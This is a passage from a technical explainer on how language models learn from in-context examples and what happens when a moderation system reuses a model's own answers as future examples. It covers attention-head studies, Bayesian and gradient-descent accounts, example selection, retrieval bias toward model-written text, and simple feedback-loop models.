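| Llama 2 (70 billion weights), no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
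| Llama 2 (70 billion weights), shuffled answers | 52.3% | 96.5% |

One injected vector therefore recovered most of the effect of ten demonstrations. It also worked in ordinary sentences. After the words "The word 'x', means", GPT-J gave the opposite of x in 1.5% of cases without the vector and 55.2% with it. The ten heads attended mainly to the answers in the demonstrations, so a model-written answer used in a demonstration can directly influence the vector.

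To learn how several demonstrations combine, Entang Wang, Yiwei Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, measured the vector that each example produces alone. They did this by preventing the last token from attending to the other examples. They then looked for weights that would make the separate vectors add up to the vector *v* of the whole prompt:

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

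The sum pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vector, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. On average, it accounted for at least 87.5% of the real vector's variation. Injecting the sum had most of the effect of injecting the real vector. These results come mainly from a version of Google's Gemma 2 with about 2 billion weights and prompts of three to ten examples.

The heads usually attended more to later examples than to earlier ones. They also attended more to unambiguous examples than to ambiguous ones. If the task is to put words into lower case, "cat → cat" is ambiguous because it also fits the rule "repeat the word", whereas "Dog → dog" does not. The preference for unambiguous examples grew when examples could draw on information from the ones before them. The researchers could remove it by replacing the ambiguous examples' keys with keys from unambiguous ones.

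Function vectors also encode the format of the examples. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied models with 7 to 72 billion weights. They extracted vectors for seven tasks from open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. Vectors for the same task were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions.

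In one test, a prompt led Llama 3.1 to translate "salty" into French. Injecting a vector from English examples of opposites made "sweet" 56 percentage points more likely. A vector from French examples favoured French words instead, and a vector from multiple-choice examples made an opening bracket 53 points more likely. When stored answers are reused as examples, a model may therefore copy their language and layout as well as their decisions.

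### Switching heads off

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In each model they took the 2% of heads that scored highest for induction and the 2% that scored highest for carrying function vectors. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. Function-vector heads still typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so the two scores were related.

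The researchers then disabled heads by replacing their outputs with averages, and gave the models ten demonstrations of each of 19 tasks. Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy substantially, while disabling induction heads lowered it less. When the researchers disabled only the induction heads that did not also carry function vectors, models with more than a billion weights lost about as little accuracy as they did from disabling random heads. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

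The result was reversed for the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million weights, disabling induction heads reduced this improvement more than disabling function-vector heads did. Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies therefore comes from using the same name for two abilities, since a model can get better at predicting a text as the text gets longer without getting better at learning a task from a few examples.

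Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, which led Yin and Steinhardt to speculate that learning to copy helps a model develop the more general mechanism. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested how far the later ability depends on copying. The researchers trained a model with 1 billion weights but ignored its errors on the 31.7% of training tokens that it could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching pair of tokens.

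The resulting model was 66% less accurate than a normally trained one at continuing repeated random sequences. It still learned tasks that require producing an answer rather than finding it in the question.

| Tasks and prompts | Normal training | Copying suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks, ordinary examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| All 34 tasks, no example has the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |
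| 3 sentence-level tasks, ordinary examples | 39.2% | 9.4% |
| 3 sentence-level tasks, no example has the right answer | 4.7% | 18.1% |

The results for sentence-level tasks are the most relevant to labelling. The normally trained model did well only when the right answer could appear among the demonstrations' answers, so it probably got many answers by copying labels. The moderation site has two labels, and both will often be in the prompt, so copying may matter more there than for naming capitals. The main comparison used one training run of each kind, although a test with 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends.

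Induction heads had a larger effect in other ablations. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights and removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. Scores on a set of simple tasks fell by 22.6%, 14.6% and 19.5%. Removing the same number of random heads changed scores by +17.0%, −4.2% and −4.0%. However, this test did not spare heads that might also carry function vectors, and sparing them removed most of the effect in Yin and Steinhardt's larger models. Sabry and Belz also mixed copying exercises into the training text of some models. This increased induction activity but did not reliably improve learning from examples, and at 1 billion weights the model trained only on natural text did best on the simple tasks.

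Copying may depend more on a channel that attention heads share than on individual heads. Richard Zhe Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used a model's weights to work out which components can pass information to one another. In six models with up to 6.9 billion weights, deleting two directions from the vectors that all the components read and write removed 82% to 96% of the copying ability.

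A model's architecture also affects which heads it relies on. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared a standard model of 3 billion weights with two variants. One variant grew during training by duplicating its layers, and the other ran the text twice through a shared block of layers. In all three models, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for learning from examples, but both variants relied more on induction heads than the standard model did.

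With 9% of heads disabled, the harm from losing function-vector heads levelled off early in the text, while the harm from losing induction heads kept growing and, in the two variants, eventually became greater. Long prompts full of retrieved cases might therefore encourage copying more than short ones, though this experiment measured prediction of web text, not labelling.

Some attention heads suppress the right answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) gave three small models four labelled pairs of numbers and asked them to label a fifth by the same hidden rule, such as answering A if the sum was above 7 and B otherwise. Among the heads that responded to the examples' labels, some supported the right answer and others suppressed it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and type of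 rule.

In one combination, removing the supporting heads lowered the log-odds of the right answer by 0.25, removing the suppressing heads raised them by 0.29, and removing both left them almost unchanged. An experiment that removed only the whole group would have missed both effects. The models had between 0.4 and 1.4 billion weights and performed poorly on the task. In that combination, accuracy started at 54.6%, barely above guessing. One group of suppressing heads supported right answers when the task was to give opposites, so the suppressing heads are not simply faulty.

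Ablation shows which components matter but not what they compute together. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) separates recognising which answers are possible from learning which inputs go with which answers, and finds different attention heads for each. The two main mathematical accounts differ in emphasis in a similar way. One treats examples as clues to a task the model already knows, and the other as material for learning a new task.

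### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

During pretraining, a model processes texts of many kinds, each with its own regularities. On the Bayesian account, the examples in a prompt are evidence about which task produced them, and the model's answer is an average over the possible tasks, weighted by how probable each one is:

p(y | x, D) = Σ_θ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D)

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) × Π_i p(y_i | x_i, θ)

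Here *D* is the set of demonstrations, θ is a possible task, and p(θ) is the task's probability before any examples.

Suppose a model could follow either of two moderation policies for comments with mild swearing. The strict policy removes 90% of them and the lenient policy removes 20%. Without examples, the model gives the strict policy a probability of 60%, so the probability of "remove" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. A "keep" example has a probability of 0.1 under the strict policy and 0.8 under the lenient one, so adding one to the prompt lowers the strict policy's probability to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.32), or about 16%.

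| Examples in the prompt | Probability of strict policy | Probability of "remove" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 62% |
| One "keep" | 16% | 31% |
| One "remove" | 87% | 81% |
| Two "keep" | 2% | 22% |

Theory gives good reason to expect something like this. If each training text follows one of many hidden tasks, the best possible next-token predictor uses exactly this rule, and training pushes a model towards the best prediction. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) proved a version of this result in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* and demonstrated the behaviour in small models they trained on artificial text.

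The function-vector experiments also fit this account. A single vector can replace ten demonstrations, which suggests that the demonstrations mainly select a task the model can already do. The account explains why ambiguous examples should count for less, since an example equally probable under two tasks leaves their relative odds unchanged.

The account fails a test that uses a model's own answers as examples. Suppose the model in the table draws its answer at random according to its probabilities, and the software adds that answer to the prompt as an example. In 62% of cases the new example is "remove" and the probability of "remove" rises to 81%. In the other 38% the new example is "keep" and the probability of "remove" falls to 31%. The average probability of "remove" stays at 0.62 × 0.81 + 0.38 × 0.31 = 0.62. Every Bayesian predictor has this property, called the martingale property,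 when the order of the examples carries no information.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found that large language models violated this property and that their uncertainty did not shrink with more examples in the way Bayesian inference requires. The heavier weight on later examples that Entang Wang and colleagues observed is also evidence against the Bayesian account, since a Bayesian predictor would ignore the order. These findings rule out exact Bayesian inference in the tested models, though a model could still approximate it well enough for the account to be useful.

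### In-context learning as gradient descent

Gradient descent, the standard method for training models, repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. According to the second account, attention changes a model's prediction roughly as a few steps of gradient descent on the demonstrations would, but the weights stay the same.

The mathematics is simplest for a linear predictor f(x) = w · x, where w is a list of weights. If the error is half the sum of the squared differences between answers and predictions, one step with learning rate η changes the prediction for a new input *x* by

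Δf(x) = η Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i)) (x_i · x)

This has nearly the same form as attention. The new input acts as the query, the examples' inputs as keys, and the prediction errors as values. The main difference is that standard attention applies an exponential to the scores and makes the weights add up to 1.

In the first section, multiplying the new comment's embedding by those of the stored insult and the recipe comment gave 7 and 6. We count the insult's answer, "remove", as +1 and the recipe comment's answer, "keep", as −1. If the predictor starts at zero and η is 0.1, the new prediction is 0.1 × (7 − 6) = 0.1, a slight lean towards "remove".

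Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that a layer of simplified attention can carry out a step of gradient descent exactly. When they trained small transformers on regression problems, where the task is to predict a number, the models came to behave in much the same way. Kapl and colleagues note that evidence of this kind comes from restricted regression settings.

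The resemblance between in-context learning and gradient descent weakens in models trained on ordinary text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared in-context learning with actual gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. The two methods gave inconsistent results across datasets and numbers of examples, and the order of the examples affected one more than the other.

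The finding that examples add up to one vector does not favour either account, because both add something up across the examples. Gradient descent adds up their errors, and Bayesian inference multiplies probabilities, which amounts to adding their logarithms.

### When the examples are the model's own answers

The head studies above did not use models' own answers as demonstrations, and their largest models had about 70 billion weights. These studies and the two accounts provide only predictions about prompts that contain models' own answers.

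If a model mostly copies text literally, who wrote an example makes no difference. Suppose several stored answers begin "This comment breaks our rules because". Once a new answer begins "This comment", an induction head makes the rest of the phrase more likely, and write-back then saves another copy for later prompts. Sabry and Belz cite research that links models getting stuck in repetition to overly dominant induction heads. Copying should be strongest when a new case closely resembles a stored one, and should have little effect when they share no wording or labels.

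Bayesian inference predicts a broader effect, because the examples also reveal what kind of policy or author produced them. In the previous section's case of two human "keep" decisions and four model-made "remove" decisions, the probability of "remove" is 22% given only the human decisions and 83% given all six. The formula multiplies the probabilities of the four model decisions as if they were independent evidence, although all four may come from a single tendency of the model. A reasoner who knew they did would ignore them and stay at 22%.

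Once the strict policy becomes more probable, the model should also become stricter about comments that share no words with the examples. Similarly, a series of cautious or long-winded answers could strengthen a persona, a general character that shapes answers on unrelated subjects.

The martingale property applies to answers drawn at random, but software that labels data often takes the most probable answer every time. In the example, the probability of "remove" starts at 62%, so the model would answer "remove". With that answer in the prompt, the probability would rise to 81%, and after a second such answer, to 88%. It would then approach 90%, the strict policy's own rate.

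Gradient descent leads to a similar prediction. If the model's estimate for a comment is 0.62 and the store records 0.62, the error is zero and the example changes nothing. If the store instead records 1 for "remove", the error is 0.38, which pushes later predictions towards removal. If answers were sampled using the model's estimate, 62% would be 1 and 38% would be 0, so the average error would be 0.62 × 0.38 − 0.38 × 0.62 = 0. Both accounts therefore predict that saving only the winning answer can turn a moderate leaning into a strong one.

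Reuse can also pull a model back to its prior. Two human "keep" examples lowered the example model's probability of "remove" from 62% to 22%. Answers the model gives when retrieval finds no similar human decision still reflect its prior. If the software stores those answers too, the probability of "remove" rises again as they displace the human examples.

The same tendency can also make a pattern less common. If the examples contain a phrase that the model would seldom use by itself, the model may use it less often than the examples do, so the phrase becomes rarer as new answers replace old examples.

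How strongly the examples influence a model depends partly on its training. In an experiment with small image classifiers, Kapl and colleagues kept each class's label constant throughout training and also showed it in the examples. The models first became good at reading labels from the examples, then gradually lost some of this ability as they stored the labels in their weights. The grown and looped versions kept more of it than a standard model with the same number of layers.

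## Choosing which examples a model sees

The operator of a labelling system can choose which examples go into the prompt, but usually can't change how the model uses them. The operator decides how many examples to show, how similar they should be to the new case, how much they should differ from one another, what order to put them in and whose answers to include. These choices interact, because a wrong stored answer does far more damage in some prompts than in others.

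### Number, similarity, variety and order

The first few examples tend to help most. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) varied the number of randomly drawn examples for two models. Four examples clearly improved the results, but going beyond eight added little. A few examples may be enough to show the format, the possible answers and the kind of text to expect. More can help when each is separate evidence about the right decision, as in Case Law Grounding.

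Most systems retrieve the stored cases closest to the new one. *In-Context Learning with Iterative Demonstration Selection* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared this with random choice, giving OpenAI's GPT-3.5 four examples for each of 100 questions per task. Similar examples produced 90 correct answers on news topics, and random ones produced 88. The scores were 85 and 84 on yes-or-no questions, and 76 and 79 on common-sense questions. These gaps are too small to favour either method. The random method also drew new examples for each of three votes, while the similar method reused the same four, so the test partly compared varied prompts with fixed ones.

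A similar example can mislead a model. In one of the mistakes, GPT-3.5 was asked which place would be hardest to dust, and the right answer was "attic". The closest stored questions were also about dust. One, about where dust accumulates, had the answer "most buildings". That was also an option in the new question, and GPT-3.5 chose it. The option had a different letter in each question, so the model had copied the answer's content rather than its letter.

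Qin and colleagues get more variety by searching with the model's reasoning about a case instead of the case itself. The model reasons again with the retrieved examples, and the software searches again with the new reasoning. The final answer is the majority vote over several rounds. This beat the other selection methods they tried, but it creates another feedback loop, since faulty reasoning could retrieve cases that support it.

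The order of the examples can matter as much as the choice. *Similar Is Not Useful* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites language-model studies in which choice and order changed accuracy by tens of points. The misleading dust question was the last of the four examples, and the previous section described attention heads that favour later examples. A single case can't show that position caused the mistake, but an operator can test for order effects by shuffling the examples and checking whether the answer changes.

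### When random labels do little harm

Suppose the moderation software shows the model 16 past comments but labels each one "keep" or "remove" by coin toss. The model's answers may get only slightly worse. Min and colleagues ran this kind of test with six language models, ranging from 774 million to 175 billion weights, on 26 datasets, including hate speech detection, and drew the examples at random from each dataset. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points. The drop averaged 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

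In a smaller set of tests, even examples whose labels were all wrong were better than no examples, although GPT-J's classification score fell by nearly 10%. Other changes reduced scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences reduced scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words did so by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. The models seem to have used the examples mainly to identify what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible. They could then use what they had learned in training to match texts with answers.

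### The copying effect

Several of the same researchers soon found an exception in *Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022), which repeated the comparison using the examples closest to each new text. GPT-J then did much worse with random labels than with correct ones. In one case, the new text was a review saying that a music player might be cool but was "not worth the price". The examples included a very similar review, and the model gave the new text whichever label that review carried, "great" or "terrible".

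They call this the copying effect. To measure it, they included an example identical to the new text and gave it either the right or the wrong label. The table shows how often the model answered with that label.

| Label on the identical example | GPT-J (6 billion weights) | GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| Wrong | 73.9% | 81.7% |

The results for wrong labels are a better measure of copying, because a model would often give the right label without copying. GPT-J classified about 84% of these reviews correctly when given ordinary, correctly labelled examples, but only 26% when the examples included an identical review with a wrong label.

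The two findings are compatible if an example's influence grows with its similarity to the new case. Sixteen loosely related examples each have a small influence, and if their labels are random, these influences largely cancel out. An identical example has a large influence that the others may not offset. Induction heads, which find a match earlier in the prompt and copy what followed it, would produce this pattern. AI agents that retrieve records of their own past tasks also tend to repeat what they did when a past task is very similar to the new one.

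Lyu and colleagues also found a way to reduce copying. To make examples from unlabelled text, they first took the sentences closest to each new input and gave them random labels. On six datasets, this lowered GPT-J's average accuracy from 61.0% without examples to 58.5%. They then used the sentences next to the closest ones in the source text, and replaced the labels with synonyms, such as "good" for "great". Accuracy rose to 65.8%. These changes make sense when labels are random, but if the stored labels are reliable, the operator often wants the model to copy the label of a close match.

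### Prompts with only one answer

Another reason random labels do little harm is that they are mixed. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reproduced the random-label result and then gave all the examples the same label. The six models tested had 0.8 to 8 billion weights and had not been trained to follow instructions. In the main task, they labelled descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" as "dog" or "cat". With eight examples all labelled "cat", the models recognised at most 12% of the dogs, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced.

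Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the largest model tested, recognised 86% of the dogs when the examples had balanced labels, 42% when seven of the eight were labelled "cat", and none when all eight were. A single example with the other label therefore made a large difference. In Llama 3.2 1B, the middle layers almost always contained the right answer, but later layers replaced it with the label from the examples.

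The models also favored the labels in the prompt when those labels varied. Liu labelled the examples with five nonsense words, including "foo" and "vex". Four models gave these words 42% to 67% of the probability and gave "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu considers this inconsistent with the Bayesian account of in-context learning. But a Bayesian reasoner could also conclude from eight such examples that the task uses nonsense answers.

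Similarity search can easily fill a prompt with examples that all have the same decision, because similar comments often received the same decision. If all eight retrieved comments are labelled "remove", a model like these may answer "remove" even when the new comment is harmless. Write-back makes this more likely, since each comment with a copied "remove" label can later be retrieved as an example.

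### Results in recent models

Recent small models still show the random-label result. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) found something similar in Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal, two models that process both sound and text. Shuffling the labels among the recordings did not affect how well the models followed the required format. In tasks with two or four possible labels, they learned the answer options mainly from the label text and made little use of which label went with which recording.

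Systematically wrong labels give less consistent results. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that small models do not adopt reversed labels, such as "negative" for praise. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), by contrast, found that all its models could learn reversed labels in tasks about understanding a given text, and improved with more examples. Two of these models, each with a little over 1 billion weights, gained little from correct labels but did much worse when every label was wrong. Whether a model adopts systematically wrong labels therefore seems to depend on the task and the model.

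Even one example can affect how well a model performs. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another. With a single example, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 did best on all three datasets when the example's answer was "entailment", meaning that the second sentence follows from the first. Mistral did best with other answers.

None of these experiments covers the strongest models of 2026, and training and formatting can change the effect. When Liu gave plain text prompts to models trained to follow instructions, making all the labels the same still lowered scores by 52 to 87 points. Using the chat format reduced the loss to 18 points for Llama 3.2 3B, but the benefit varied between model families. An operator can run the two simplest tests on any new model: put a copy of the test case with a wrong answer in the prompt, and,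 separately, give all the examples the same answer.

### Training a model to use examples

Some operators fine-tune a model on prompts that contain examples, so that it learns both the task and how to use retrieved examples. Malu, Malu and colleagues (*Contrast Matters*, 2026) tested how the choice of examples during this training affects the result. They trained four models with 1 to 8 billion weights, mainly on translation from English into German, Hindi, Lithuanian and Tamil.

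Models trained with random examples gradually learned to ignore them, so they gained little even when the prompt contained a close match. Models trained with only the most similar examples used close matches well, but in most settings they translated worse when the prompt had none. They were also more likely to copy from irrelevant examples. When given a sentence to translate about the Iraq Study Group presenting its report, one model output the stored Tamil translation of a sentence about a fire at Iraq's Abu Ghraib prison. The two English sentences had little in common except the word "Iraq".

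To measure copying, the researchers shuffled the translations among the examples and checked whether the output resembled a translation paired with an irrelevant sentence. Copying rose slightly when training used only similar examples and fell with the other methods. The test is artificial because a working system would not normally shuffle its translations, but the prison fire case came from an ordinary prompt.

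The best results came from training on a mix of random and similar examples. Half the training prompts contained only random examples, and a quarter contained only similar ones. The remaining quarter combined random examples with one chosen with a preference for similar sentences. A tenth of the all-random and all-similar prompts also included a paraphrase of the sentence to be translated, with its correct translation. Models trained this way did well whether or not the prompt contained a close match.

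Contrast within each prompt may not be essential. In a test without paraphrases, alternating between prompts with random examples and prompts with similar examples worked just as well. The study included no classification tasks, so it applies only indirectly to moderation. It suggests that a website training a model on retrieved cases should include some prompts where those cases are poor matches, so that the model learns when to ignore them.

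### Similar examples and useful examples

Even a correct, similar example may not help. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) argues that an example's correctness is separate from its usefulness. It tests this by changing how the example's input is expressed while keeping its answer correct. The robotics study by Li and colleagues measured usefulness directly.

Researchers used a robot-control model that receives demonstrations as examples and does tasks in a simulator, such as putting a bottle on a rack. Each task had 20 demonstrations. They drew 60 random sets of five, let the model attempt the task ten times with each set, and estimated how much each demonstration contributed to success. They then tested different ways of choosing five demonstrations on 19 tasks with new starting positions, with 760 attempts per method.

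| Five demonstrations chosen by | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Highest measured usefulness | 66.4% |
| Greatest visual similarity | 55.7% |
| Random choice | 55.5% |
| Lowest measured usefulness | 43.8% |

Choosing sets of examples by their similarity to the new scene was no better than choosing them at random. Within a task, the correlation between a set's similarity and its success was only 0.10. Similarity worked well for telling apart tasks that looked different, but no better than chance for two tasks that shared a scene and had different goals. Text embeddings can fail in a similar way, as described in the first section.

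The benefit of choosing demonstrations by usefulness nearly disappeared in sets of ten. Across the seven tasks compared, the most useful demonstrations beat the most similar ones by 12.9 points in sets of three and 11.8 points in sets of five, but by only 0.7 points in sets of ten. Measuring usefulness also required 600 attempts per task. A simpler method, trying ten random sets ten times each and keeping the best, achieved about two-thirds of the gain.

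These results are limited evidence about language models. They all come from one version of one robot model, and three other versions could not use their demonstrations well enough for the researchers to run the test. The study judged similarity by how alike the images looked, and every demonstration in a set already came from the right task. Li and colleagues cite evidence that similar examples do help language models, and that examples chosen by their effect on the model's results help more.

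A moderation site could measure usefulness the same way, by checking which stored cases lead to correct decisions on a set of test comments. People would need to label those comments independently, because otherwise the site would select the cases that best reproduce the model's existing tendencies.

### A comment with a mislabelled neighbour

Suppose the new comment is "This bloody lift is broken again", which the site's rules allow. The store contains these four similar comments.

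| Stored comment | Similarity | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| A: "The bloody lift is stuck again" | 0.95 | remove (wrong, model-made) |
| B: "This bloody printer has jammed" | 0.80 | keep |
| C: "Bloody trains, late again" | 0.75 | keep |
| D: "Fix the lift, you bloody idiot" | 0.70 | remove |

Nearest-only selection puts examples A, B and C in the prompt. Contrasting selection replaces C with D, a comment that actually breaks the rules. If we assume, as a simple model of copying, that an example's influence follows the attention formula from the previous section, with ten times its similarity as the score, the weights for A, B and C are about 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The next table compares this weighting with a simple count of the answers.

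| Examples shown | Simple count | Share of influence for "remove" |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest only | keep, 2 to 1 | 74% |
| Contrasting | remove, 2 to 1 | 83% |
| Nearest only, A corrected | keep, 3 to 0 | 0% |
| Contrasting, A corrected | keep, 2 to 1 | 6% |

If the model copies, both methods give the wrong answer while A is mislabelled. Contrast is slightly worse because it replaces a correct "keep" with another "remove". A model that worked out the rule from the examples would also struggle with the contrasting set, since A and B are similar comments with opposite answers.

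Correcting A fixes both prompts. A's disagreement with B and C is a useful warning, and the software could send any comment whose neighbours have mixed labels to a human moderator. Once A is correct, including a contrasting example has a clear advantage for other comments, because the nearest-only prompt now contains only "keep". Prompts of that kind made Liu's models unable to give another answer. If the next comment insults someone and retrieval returns the same three neighbours, the model may wrongly keep it. Example D shows the model that "remove" is also possible and which kind of comment it applies to.

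### Search and model-written text

If search ranked model-written text above equivalent human text, model-made examples would make up a larger share of prompts than of the store. This matters only when the text being searched was written by a model. The moderation site searches by comment, and its readers wrote the comments, so this bias would not favour entries labelled by models over those labelled by people. The risk arises if the site also indexes model-written summaries or explanations, or if readers post model-written comments.

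Some retrieval systems prefer model-written text, a tendency usually known as source bias. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrieval models on 14 datasets containing human-written passages and model-written versions with the same meaning. The five models trained mainly on people's judgements of which passages answered a query all favoured model-written text on every dataset, although some differences were not statistically significant.

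General-purpose embedding models, which a moderation site would be more likely to use, gave mixed results. GTE favoured model-written text on 13 of the 14 datasets, while BCE favoured human text on 12. The choice of embedding model could therefore raise or lower the share of model-made examples.

In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) reproduced the bias toward model-written text in four retrieval models trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages judged relevant to them. Models that had not yet trained on such judgements had no consistent preference. The table shows the results for one model, Contriever. Each figure is its ranking score for human text minus its score for model-written text, as a percentage of their average, so a positive figure means the model favoured human text.

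| Contriever's training | Scientific claims | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| No relevance judgements | +19.9 | +17.7 |
| MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| Human text from the same dataset | −16.5 | +96.4 |
| Model-written version of that text | −57.1 | −49.7 |

After MS MARCO training, four models favoured model-written text in seven of eight comparisons. But training doesn't always increase this bias, and in three of the eight it had weakened or reversed an existing preference for model-written text. The last row of the table describes a possible feedback loop, in which a site trains its search system on model-written entries and the system then retrieves more of them.

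It is still uncertain why retrieval models favor model-written text. Huang, Bi and colleagues found that passages people had marked as relevant were more predictable and used slightly more specific words than other passages, and that model-written text had the same features. A retrieval model could learn to treat these features as signs of relevance. But predictability alone explains little, because its correlation with ranking scores was tiny, and Xion and Nejdl found that retrieval models preferred the more predictable of two passages only about half the time. Huang, Bi and colleagues reduced the bias by balancing such features in the training data, and also by removing the related component from the embeddings.

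Search that matches words can favour either human-written or model-written text, depending on the query. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that it favoured human-written text when people wrote the queries and model-written text when a model had rephrased them. A system that asks a model to summarise each new case before searching could therefore retrieve more entries that contain model-written summaries.

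*Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a simulation in which model-written pages took up a much larger share of the top ten results than of the pool being searched. When they made up half the pool, they filled 68% or 76% of the top ten, depending on the ranking method. At 67% of the pool, they filled about 80%. The accuracy of the final answers barely changed, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the shift. The researchers had told a model to write these pages to rank well, and the pages were more often correct than the originals. Model-written pages did not always rank highly. When they were deliberately misleading, they filled 19% of the top ten under word matching and almost none of it when a language model did the ranking.

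Studies also differ on whether language models prefer model-written text when they judge or choose texts. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) had a model judge how relevant documents were to a query, and found no general preference for versions that another model had rewritten. In an experiment with product descriptions, however, language models chose GPT-4's version over a human one 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose it 36% of the time. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed that experiment and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. Across products, research abstracts and films, the estimated extra preference was 1.9 points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). Using a different model to choose the examples may therefore do little to reduce a general preference for model-written text.

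## What repeated reuse does to the rate of a behaviour

Write-back turns a language model's answers into new examples, so a small shift in one round can grow, level off or fade over many rounds. Simple mathematical models help to work out which of these will happen. The ones below track a single behaviour and assume that examples are drawn from the store at random instead of by similarity, and that the language model always responds to a given mix of examples in the same way. They can explain a pattern but can't predict the figures for a real system.

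### Gain and fixed points

Let *p* be the share of stored examples that show a behaviour, such as removing a comment that contains only mild swearing, and let f(p) be the share of new answers that show it. If the moderation site replaces all its stored examples with the new answers after each round, the next round starts from f(p), the one after that from f(f(p)), and so on.

The gain is the slope of f, where f(p) is the share of new answers that show the behaviour when a share p of the examples show it. If raising the share among the examples by 1 point raises the share among new answers by 0.8 points, the gain is 0.8. A share for which f(p) = p is a fixed point, because reuse leaves it unchanged. Each round of reuse multiplies a small deviation from a fixed point by the gain. A deviation of 5 points shrinks to 4, then 3.2, then 2.6 if the gain is 0.8, and grows to 6, then 7.2, then 8.6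 if the gain is 1.2. A fixed point is stable when the slope there is between −1 and 1. If a model tends to produce a behaviour less often when more of its examples show it, the slope is negative and the share swings from one side of the fixed point to the other, but the swings still shrink if the slope is above −1.

In the simplest case, f is a straight line:

next p = b + g·p

Here *b* is the behaviour's rate when none of the examples show it, and *g* is the gain. At the fixed point, the rate *p* satisfies p = b + g·p, so p = b / (1 − g). If *b* is 2%, *p* is 10% with a gain of 0.8 and 20% with a gain of 0.9.

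| Round | Gain 0.8, starting at 0% | Gain 0.8, starting at 30% | Gain 0.9, starting at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 16.6% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 8.9% | 12.1% | 13.0% |
| Limit | 10% | 10% | 20% |

In the middle column the behaviour's rate falls, although the gain and the model are the same as in the column to its left. The outer columns show the same rate after one round, so a single test with clean examples would not show that the rate eventually levels off twice as high in one as in the other. At a gain of 1, every round adds another 2 percentage points, so the rate keeps rising until it reaches 100%.

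### Copying in proportion

Suppose a language model has no bias of its own and makes each decision as often as it appears in its examples, so that f(p) = p. The gain is then exactly 1 and every share is a fixed point, so the share changes only by chance.

When readers start discussing a new topic, the store might hold one relevant "remove" and one relevant "keep". The model copies one of the two at random, and write-back saves the answer. The split is now two to one, so the next answer has a two-thirds chance of matching the majority. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn, in which someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of "remove" answers eventually settles, but chance determines the level. With one of each at the start, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

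Early entries move the share the most. The first addition moves it by 17 points, and the thousandth by at most about 0.1 points. If the store begins with 500 of each decision, the final share will be within about 3 points of 50% in 95% of cases. A large stock of human decisions protects well against this kind of chance drift, but a new topic with two or three precedents has almost no protection. An average over many topics would hide the problem, because the expected share stays the same even as one topic drifts towards removal and another towards leniency.

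Chance has a larger effect if the site replaces its entries. Suppose it holds ten entries and replaces them all each round, drawing each decision in proportion to its share of the old ten. Eventually all ten will agree by chance, and the other decision can't return. The probability of ending with all "remove" equals the share of "remove" at the start. Biologists call this genetic drift, and *Neutral evolution* (2011) uses it as a baseline for how languages change.

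### A pull towards the prior

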